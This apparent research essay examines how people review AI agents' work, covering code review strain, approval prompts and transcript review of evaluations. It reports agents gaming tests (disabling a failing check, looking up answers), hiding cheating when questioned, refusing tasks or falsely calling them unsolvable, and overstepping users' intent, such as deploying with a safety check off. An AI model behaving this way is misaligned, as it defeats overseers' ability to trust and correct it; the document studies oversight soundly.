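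More rounds of review played a part. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%. Each request sends the change back to the author, and the reviewer has to pick it up again later. Agents may have produced worse drafts, but reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that, after outages, the firm began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code.

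In 82.8% of reviews at these firms, the reviewer already knew the code, according to the November version. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help only slowly, since new reviewers would first have to learn the code.

### More changes, larger changes and missing reasons

If agents produce more changes, the review queue grows, but each change takes as long to understand as before. Larger changes and missing explanations make each review longer. The table compares these three effects for a reviewer who starts with ten 100-line changes a week. It assumes that the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and needs five minutes to learn the purpose of a change, or 15 if the author cannot explain it.

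| Situation | Minutes per review | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 3.3 |
| 50% more changes | 20 | 5.0 |
| Changes twice as large | 35 | 5.8 |
| Author cannot explain the change | 30 | 5.0 |
| All three | 45 | 11.3 |

Meta recorded similar increases in number and size. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that lines of code per human-merged diff rose by 105.9%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in diffs. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for others to review. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

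Whether changes are growing elsewhere is less clear. Pipeline Mag reports that the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in the size of pull requests, whereas Houck cites an analysis by DX, the company behind his newsletter, in which the median size grew by 64%. Meta's figure compares one year with the next at a single company, without a comparison group. Chen and Stratton had a comparison group, but they averaged over whole firms, including changes that people wrote without agents.

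Reviewers report larger changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads. They also surveyed 2,590 others, with a response rate of 9%. In the survey, 47% said they encountered changes that were too large at least half the time. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said it happened less often.

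Longer reviews can still be less thorough. Woodruff takes the longer review times and the lack of a significant rise in bug reports as a sign that firms are putting more effort into review. But 47% of the developers in the survey said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, while 19% said they did so less often. Reviewers could be putting in more effort and still falling short if changes grow faster than review time. At a firm where changes grew as much as Meta's and review time rose by 58.5%, reviewers would spend about 23% less time on each line.

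Some changes get no review at all. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved to heavy AI use. As Osmani points out, Faros sells software to such teams, so it has an interest in the result.

A high volume of changes can eventually make each one harder to understand, too. Interviewees told Newman and colleagues that they no longer had time to read the code and learn from it, and that rapid changes made it hard to know which parts depended on which. A reviewer who knew a file well may hardly recognise it a few months later. Some developers now review related changes together so that they learn the background only once.

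### Authors who cannot explain their changes

The author used to be the quickest source of missing context, but with agents, the person who submits a change may not have read it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of developers said that, at least half the time, they encountered changes the author could not explain or justify. 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said it happened less often.

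One interviewee described asking code authors why they had not done something differently and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another wrote comments that the author passed on to an agent, so the reviewer was in effect coaching the agent through a person who added nothing. The agent still failed to make the change properly.

Agents also add things nobody asked for. A reviewer who finds an extra option in a change cannot tell whether the author wanted it, and one interviewee said that when he asked, the author often had not. In the survey, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

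Reviewers used to read a change less closely if its author had a good record, but a good record is weak evidence of the quality of code the author may not have looked at. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's work. In open-source projects, where anyone can submit a change, the author may be someone the reviewer has never met. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents described low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers as a problem, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

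Other answers were less negative. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and 20% said more often. The developers were evenly split on whether descriptions lacked the author's reasoning more often. The interviewees had a worse opinion of descriptions, perhaps because most of them had unusually heavy review loads. They also said that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. An agent can easily write a tidy description of a change for an author who could not answer a question about it.

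The reasons for an agent's change may be in its instructions or somewhere in its transcript. Sending the reviewer the whole transcript would help little, since it could take hours to read, and the author has to find the relevant passages before pointing to them. If the author never followed the run, they have to rebuild the context themselves before they can answer the reviewer's question.

This is a good reason to make authors do that work before they ask for a review. Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped most, apart from using AI to review. Among respondents, 27% put expecting authors to review their own changes in their top two, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. One engineering manager has his team write a plan with the design and the reasons for it, and keep it with the change. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the reviews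 became faster or better.

### Leaving bugs to tools

If people cannot read everything, they could focus on whether a change is worth making and fits the design, and let software look for bugs. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 71% said their reviews had already shifted towards matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and instructs its agents that people must not review code at all. By contrast, Debian, an open-source operating system, requires human review of every change.

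Speeding up reviews could be very valuable economically. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so even cheap AI work can replace only a little human work. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton that Woodruff describes, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if reviewing continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding.

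Meta already lets software approve some changes without a person. Its system, RADAR, works in stages:

1. It checks whether the change is eligible, based on who or what wrote it and which code it affects.
2. A model scores the risk that the change will cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes continue. For changes by bots, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% for sources with a good record.
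3. A language model reads the code. It must be confident that every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding tests.
4. Changes that fail any stage go to a human reviewer.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues reported on it. These changes were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have done better than average whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

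The results therefore support automatic review of routine changes more than dividing every review between people and tools. Reviewers often need to know the intent behind a change to recognise a bug. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way people view mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. This was close to a silent defect, an error that passes every check the reviewer is shown, and finding it required someone who knew how people used the product.

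AI reviewers also miss things. In the same survey, 54% of developers said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. Still, 78% said AI made their reviews better, and 68% said it made them faster. Developers who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

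*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company's attempt to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues, the review load rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review. The division of labour can weaken under that much pressure, and people may stop judging the design as well as checking the details.

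Reading the details is also how reviewers learn the design. A developer who had built a review agent told Newman and colleagues that he was reluctant to let it run on its own because reviewing was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. If enough reviewers stop reading code, fewer will already know the code they are asked to judge, and reviewers will have to rebuild more context for each review. The survey does not yet show a clear decline, since 43% said review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed.

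## Approving actions while an agent works

Code review comes too late for some of an agent's mistakes, such as running a command that deletes a folder. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and ask for permission. The person answering often started the run and may be watching it, so they have less context to rebuild than a code reviewer. But these requests come much more often than code reviews, and each one interrupts either the agent or the person.

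### What an approval prompt leaves out

The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file. If the rules require permission, the harness pauses the run and shows the action to the user. The agent carries on if the user allows the action and looks for another way if the user refuses. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can also approve that type of action for the rest of the session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that have the user approve a whole plan instead.

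An approval prompt for a file edit can show the lines that would change. A prompt for a command usually shows only the command, and its effects can be hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

A person may be unable to judge even a clear command without the history. The first two columns of this table come from incidents described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the third lists what they would need to know.

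| What happened earlier | Proposed action | What the person must recall or look up |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" | Delete branches on the shared server | Whether the request covered shared branches, and whether anyone still uses them |
| The user wrote "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | Which job belongs to the user, and how the agent chose this one |
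| A safety check stopped a deployment | Deploy again with the check switched off | That the check failed, and why |

Anthropic built a model to make these approval decisions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left those out so that the agent could not persuade the model to approve an action. It also found that including them made the model worse at catching overreach.

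The model still allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already agreed to. The person who wrote the request should find it easier to judge what they agreed to, provided they remember what they wrote. Showing the original request beside the command would help, and reading it would take only a few seconds.

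### How often users approve, interrupt and switch prompts off

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when asked about the approach.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers needed little context to see the danger, which suggests that they weren't paying attention and that a better summary of the run would probably not have helped much.

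Anthropic used the result to argue for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, and people may be more careful on real projects. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse after more prompts, since the stakes were the same throughout.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work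 well only if the user notices the problem before it does damage.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often allowed some kinds of action without checking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software should not assume that the user would give the same answer next time.

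Developers of agents are now replacing many approval prompts with automatic checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed the user's approval in manual mode. A reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

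In OpenAI's snapshot, this increases the average gap between approval requests from 14 actions to more than 3,300. The user has far fewer requests to get tired of, but each one is more likely to concern a difficult case and may follow a long stretch of work that nobody watched.

### Missing defects with the context at hand

A person can miss an error even when there is almost no context to rebuild. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the visible checks on another and contained a silent defect on the third.

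The participants were present throughout and could reopen the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run and pass a set of basic checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that these did not cover every requirement.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, where a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 participants fixed agent code that ignored refunds when adding up a member's charges, but only one of 12 fixed agent code that merged back-to-back classes in the same room.

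Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect unresolved, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but often in ways that could not expose the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

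| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Resolved the defect this way | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects by other routes. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A participant could have exposed the refund error by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total was not zero. Even with the requirements on the screen, the participant had to think of a case where the code might break them.

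Spending more time helped, though it is hard to say how much. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people.

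The resolution rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. They recognised more of the defects in the second round, though they didn't check more often. A recent failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

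The tasks were short and artificial, and at least one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when they are responsible for the result. But a reviewer of a long run has to find the requirements and the relevant steps before starting the kind of checking that went wrong here. Tools that speed up context rebuilding won't do much to improve that checking unless they also suggest what to test.

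### How much human attention deployed agents receive

One way to measure human attention is to count the steps an agent takes before a person gets involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of deployed systems, including pilots, run at most ten steps. This figure is based on the 60 respondents who answered that question, 47% of whom reported fewer than five steps.

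Pan and colleagues also studied 20 deployments through interviews. In 16 of them, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an AI agent for insurance always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. A reviewer who knows the sequence has less to learn than one might expect from the number of steps, because only the contents change from case to case.

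The survey ran from July to October 2025 and mainly reached the professional networks of Pan and colleagues, who caution against treating its percentages as fixed estimates. Some agents already worked alone for much longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted at least 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The median turn was about 45 seconds.

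Another measure is the share of finished cases that a person has to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated this for 16 agent systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer. Answers above a threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

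R = q·a + (1 − q)·h

where *q* is the share of answers accepted automatically, *a* is how often those are right, and *h* is how often the clinician's review gives the right result. Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on another 375. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5 qualified with 29.6% of cases going to review, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of its automatically accepted answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, as calculated from the published figures. In 375 cases, GPT-5.4 needed 36 more reviews, which would take 12 hours at 20 minutes each.

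No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that review would give the right result 90% of the time, so no system could exceed 90% reliability, however many cases went to review. GPT-5.4's threshold would not qualify if review were right less than 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5's would not qualify if it were right less than 67.7% of the time.

The 39% in *Looks Fine to Me* is well below both. The comparison is loose, because passing checks gave the programmers a reason to relax, while a clinician who receives a case because the agent was unsure has a reason to look closely. Still, anyone using this method should measure how well their reviewers do before deciding how many cases to send them.

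### How often to stop an agent

If an agent stops often, each review covers only a few steps, but the person has to return to the task many times. If it stops rarely, the person returns less often but has more to read each time, and an early error can spoil more of the work that follows. Suppose a person reviews a run of 120 steps under these assumptions:

- Returning to the task takes 2 minutes at each stop.
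- Reading takes 15 seconds per step.
- Each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error.
- The reviewer notices every error at the next stop, and each step from the error to that stop costs 1 minute to redo.

| Steps between stops | Stops | Minutes per stop | Returning and reading, minutes | Expected rework, minutes | Total, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2.25 | 270 | 2 | 272 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.25 | 78 | 7 | 85 |
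| 15 | 8 | 5.75 | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| 30 | 4 | 9.5 | 38 | 31 | 69 |
| 60 | 2 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| 120 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 75 | 107 |

Stopping about every 15 steps takes the least total time, but any interval from 10 to 30 steps adds no more than about five minutes. Stopping at every step takes more than four times as long.

A formula gives nearly the same answer. Let *k* be the number of steps between stops, *a* the minutes needed to return to the task, *p* the chance of an error per step and *c* the minutes lost per wasted step. A stretch of *k* steps contains an error with probability of about *pk*, and an error wastes half the stretch on average. Returning therefore costs *a/k* minutes per step of the run, and rework costs about *cpk/2*. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

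k ≈ √(2a / cp) = √(4 / 0.02) ≈ 14.

Reading time per step does not affect the best interval as long as the person reads each step once. Because of the square root, even large changes in the assumptions have only a moderate effect. If errors are a quarter as common, the best interval only doubles, to about 30 steps. It is about three steps for someone already watching, who needs six seconds to turn to the prompt, and about 40 for someone who needs ten minutes to get back into the task.

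Forgetting changes the answer much more. If the reviewer remembers nothing between stops and rereads the run from the beginning each time, eight stops take 169 minutes in total, compared with 100 for two. Frequent stops therefore make sense only if the reviewer can continue from where they left off, which is harder when they oversee several agents.

When reviewers miss errors, stopping the agent less often also makes sense, because a stop saves rework only if the reviewer notices something wrong. If reviewers could notice only 39% of errors, the best interval between stops would be about 24 steps. They would miss the other 61% however often the agent stopped, so improving the checks would help more than changing the schedule.

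Spacing the stops evenly is also too simple. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied typically went wrong early, which is a reason to put more of the stops near the start. The calculation also assumes that a person can undo any mistake in a minute per step. Deleting a database may be impossible to undo, so an agent should stop before doing it even if its last review was one step ago.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a similar model on people. They used it to schedule pauses in the agent's work that would minimise the expected time to confirm the work, find any error, correct it and redo the later steps. With these pauses, 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster on average than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the pauses. The best schedule in the table takes 40% less time than a single check at the end, but the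 table's numbers are invented and leave out the time the agent spends working.

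## Transcript review at evaluation organisations

Organisations that test AI agents usually let thousands of runs finish, rarely stopping one to approve an action. They then try to work out whether the scores reflect what the models can do. A model with a low score may lack an ability, but it may also have refused the task or been missing a program it needed, and a model with a high score may have cheated. The evidence is in the transcripts, but evaluators have far too many to read.

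### Refusals and broken tools in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a detailed account of its practice. The paper covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden string called a flag. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, which would take about 42 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed.

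The team read first and automated later:

1. People read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a fault in the test.
2. Programs measured the length of every transcript, the types of message in it and the tools the agent had called.
3. Programs searched the text for telltale phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".
4. A language model, GPT-4.1, went through a subset of the transcripts one agent message at a time and marked whether each message contained a given statement, such as that the task was unsolvable.

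The team used its initial reading to decide what to count. Reviewers had noticed that one model, which UK AISI calls B4, kept refusing tasks. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in these were refusals. B4 usually submitted the refusals through the tool meant for flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, so UK AISI could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks in those attempts. Once a person has understood one such transcript, a program can find the others without anyone rebuilding the context of each.

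Three other models often gave up more politely. On ten tasks that no model solved, 20 to 60% of their messages told the user that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. They called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness expected a tool call in every message. Different prompts might have improved their results.

UK AISI found that scanning single messages was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts. But scanning single messages can't expose a fault that appears only when someone compares them. In the renamed-account run, the message beginning "Hi Alex" would have looked harmless on its own.

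Scanning 90 long, failed transcripts cost about £30 per statement and £300 in total. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000, though shorter transcripts would cost less. The team only spot-checked the results, and acknowledges that a statistical check would have been better.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) turned such experience into a general procedure. Evaluators define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and only then use the results. The paper uses "scanner" for any automated check for a pattern, whether a text search or a monitor.

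Evaluation organisations recommend that people read some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. Reading five turns on either side of a moment of interest can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. They also suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. Reviewers who read only the start and end can notice refusals but are likely to miss the root error, which in *LongRCA Bench* typically came about two-thirds of the way through.

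Their worked example is a monitor for refusals. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" had missed many refusals because models phrase them in varied ways. The monitor's labels matched a researcher's in 99.0% of 400 samples. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect subtler faults. Even for refusals, the team had to widen its definition after noticing, while reviewing the results, that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable.

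### Looking for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its old logs for agents that had passed a test in a way the test's designers did not intend. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the monitoring system. Three models each receive the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples. For each suspected case of cheating, they return a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

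This design gives the monitor much of the context that a human reviewer would otherwise have to rebuild. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the models often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating when they weren't given the intended solution. The message numbers let people go straight to the suspicious passage. CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" monitors that flagged, for example, any internet search. People reviewed the flags and used the false alarms to refine the monitors' instructions.

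People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported:

| Test | How the agent passed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | Five by o4-mini |
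| CVE-Bench (15 security tasks) | Affected the target server without using the intended vulnerability | Several, by five models |

In one o4-mini case, the agent had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, but it disabled the check instead. A reviewer who saw only the passing tests would have had no reason to object.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. CAISI warns that its monitor may have missed cases.

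UK AISI ran a similar search on its own cybersecurity tests in 2026, using a monitor that labels both whole trajectories and single actions. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the agent about cheating is unreliable, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when questioned and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. Reviewers therefore have to examine the actions. UK AISI also has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes.

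Reviewing transcripts after a run can also come too late. In July 2026, agents in one UK AISI test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that general security monitoring alerted staff, who began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Checking for similar actions elsewhere in the 122 runs took hours and days of automated scanning and expert reading, which found such actions in ten. UK AISI is now adding monitoring that checks runs as they happen.

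### Finding a fault in 1% of transcripts

Reading a random sample works well for common faults such as B4's refusals, but badly for rare ones. Suppose that ten of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault, and that a reviewer recognises every fault they read. If the reviewer reads 50 transcripts at random, the chance of seeing no fault at all is

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (941/951) ≈ 0.60.

The table shows how this chance falls with more reading, at 30 minutes per transcript.

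| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing no fault | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 35% | 50 hours |
| 260 | 5% | 130 hours |
| 500 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

A 1% rate of test gaming is realistic. CAISI found that o4-mini had gamed the tests in five of 498 software repairs. A reviewer who read 50 of the 498 transcripts at random would have had a 59% chance of missing all five.

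A scanner changes which transcripts the reviewer reads. Suppose it flags 58 of the 1,000 transcripts, and the reviewer reads those in about 29 hours and confirms a fault in eight. In 25 hours of reading transcripts at random, the reviewer would have found half a fault on average.

But the flagged transcripts alone can't show how many faults the scanner missed. The reviewer sees the same eight faults and 50 false alarms whether the collection contains ten faults or 80, though the scanner caught 80% of the faults in the first case and only 10% in the second. The missed faults are all in the 942 transcripts that nobody has opened.

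Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to sample transcripts that the scanner did not flag. A random sample of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one missed fault if the scanner had missed 72, but only a 10% chance if it had missed two. Finding none would rule out a very bad scanner but would not prove that the scanner is good, because up to 53 faults could remain at 95% confidence, and the scanner might have caught as few as 13%. If the reviewer read 300 and found none, up to seven could remain at the same confidence level, and the scanner would have caught at least 53%. Reading 300 would take 150 hours, about five times as long as reading the flagged transcripts.

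Evaluators can save some of this time by testing the scanner on faults they already know about. UK AISI estimated how often its cheating monitor missed cases by running it on examples people had found by hand. This estimate may be too low if the faults people find are also easy for a monitor to find. Evaluators have to repeat the check when they change the scanner's model, because models respond differently to the same instructions. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which followed the seven steps, found that the choice of model mattered.

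Some faults leave no trace in transcripts for a scanner to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends scanning for agents that gain access to a test's answers. But if the answers are accessible and no agent has found them yet, the transcripts will not show the fault.

### What human reading costs, and how well models judge

*TRAIL* is one of the few projects to record both what human reading cost and how long it took. It paid annotators $12.66 per transcript for 148 transcripts. Each took 30 to 40 minutes, so the pay was roughly $19 to $25 an hour. The annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per transcript. At the same pay and speed, a first reading of UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts would cost about $81,000 and take 3,200 to 4,300 hours, around two years of full-time work for one person, though cybersecurity experts would probably charge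 much more.

In 2025, models could not reliably review transcripts. *TRAIL* tested eight models on identifying both the type and the location of errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on transcripts of research questions and 5% on transcripts of software repairs. The software transcripts exceeded the input limits of three of the models. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the easier question of whether a run had done what the user asked. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Swapping the two instructions in a pair turned a competent recording into a faulty run. In one example, the instruction specified a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed the person correctly colouring and exporting a pentagon.

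The table gives results for the 528 runs that three other models found hardest to judge. The last column gives the average for the remaining runs, excluding a set that Lù and colleagues kept for development.

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Faulty runs rejected | Average, hard runs | Average, easier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
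| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |

Judges with tools could choose which screenshots and actions to inspect, while judges without tools received a fixed version of the run. Tools raised GPT-5.5's average on the hard runs from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen did 7.2 points worse with them.

The best judge depends on how its verdicts are used. At GPT-5.5's error rates, a scan of the 1,000 transcripts in the sampling example would catch nine of the ten faults but also flag about 280 sound runs. Qwen would flag only about 60 sound runs but miss four of the ten faults. Both would do better on a typical collection because it would include many easier runs.

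The judges had most trouble identifying side effects. One run completed a project update but also posted it to a channel for all staff, which the user had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, but GPT-5.5 did not. When Lù and colleagues withheld the user's instruction, Qwen judged 98.9% of both the valid and the faulty runs successful. The faulty runs looked complete, and their errors could be found only by comparing them with the user's request.

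People reviewed the 850 faulty runs in 212.5 hours, or exactly 15 minutes each, which suggests a fixed allowance rather than a measurement. They confirmed all 850 as faulty, as expected given how Lù and colleagues had made them. Reviewers had more difficulty approving the 850 runs that were supposed to be correct, and the project dropped 327 of these because of concerns they could not resolve.

The benchmark may not predict how well models judge real agents, which also get stuck in loops, crash or drift from the task. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so it is unclear how far 80.9% is from what people could achieve.

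### Turning long runs into evidence for experts

Other tools are meant to help reviewers search transcripts faster, but leave the verdict to them. Transluce, a research organisation, built Docent, which uses language models to help people explore large transcript collections. In one collection, Docent revealed that agents kept trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on InterCode, a benchmark sometimes used to assess cyber risk, from 68.6% to 78%.

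A keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 presented a method called Automated Information Triage, which consults the experts before it scans anything. As ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence* describes it, the method has three stages:

1. Experts decide what the evaluation is meant to show, what counts as success, which milestones and files matter, and how to grade them.
2. Scanners search the transcript, other software analyses the files that the agent produced, and a model adds its judgements.
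3. The reviewer receives an account of the run, its key decision points and evidence with links to the source.

The experts learn the goal and success criteria once, and reviewers could then reuse that work for every run of the same task. The talk left open whether the signals are valid, whether they transfer to other tasks, and when helping a reviewer becomes automated judgement.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied a similar tool to a single run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The agent and its 79 sub-agents generated 13 million tokens, which would take about 680 hours to read at Brysbaert's speed. The tool's report puts the lead agent's activities on a timeline beside its sub-agents, token use and messages from the human operator. A reviewer can follow any label back to the transcript.

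A model assigned one research activity to each of the lead agent's 580 outputs, and labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. A reviewer can check those two in minutes, but the claim that the agent rarely formed hypotheses depends on the other 578 labels, just as a scanner's catch rate depends on the transcripts it did not flag. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity was absent.

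They had the model label every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. As they point out, this measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake five times. The timeline also labels sub-agents by what the lead agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who reads only the timeline accepts most of the transcript without checking it.

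### METR's 5,305 coding transcripts

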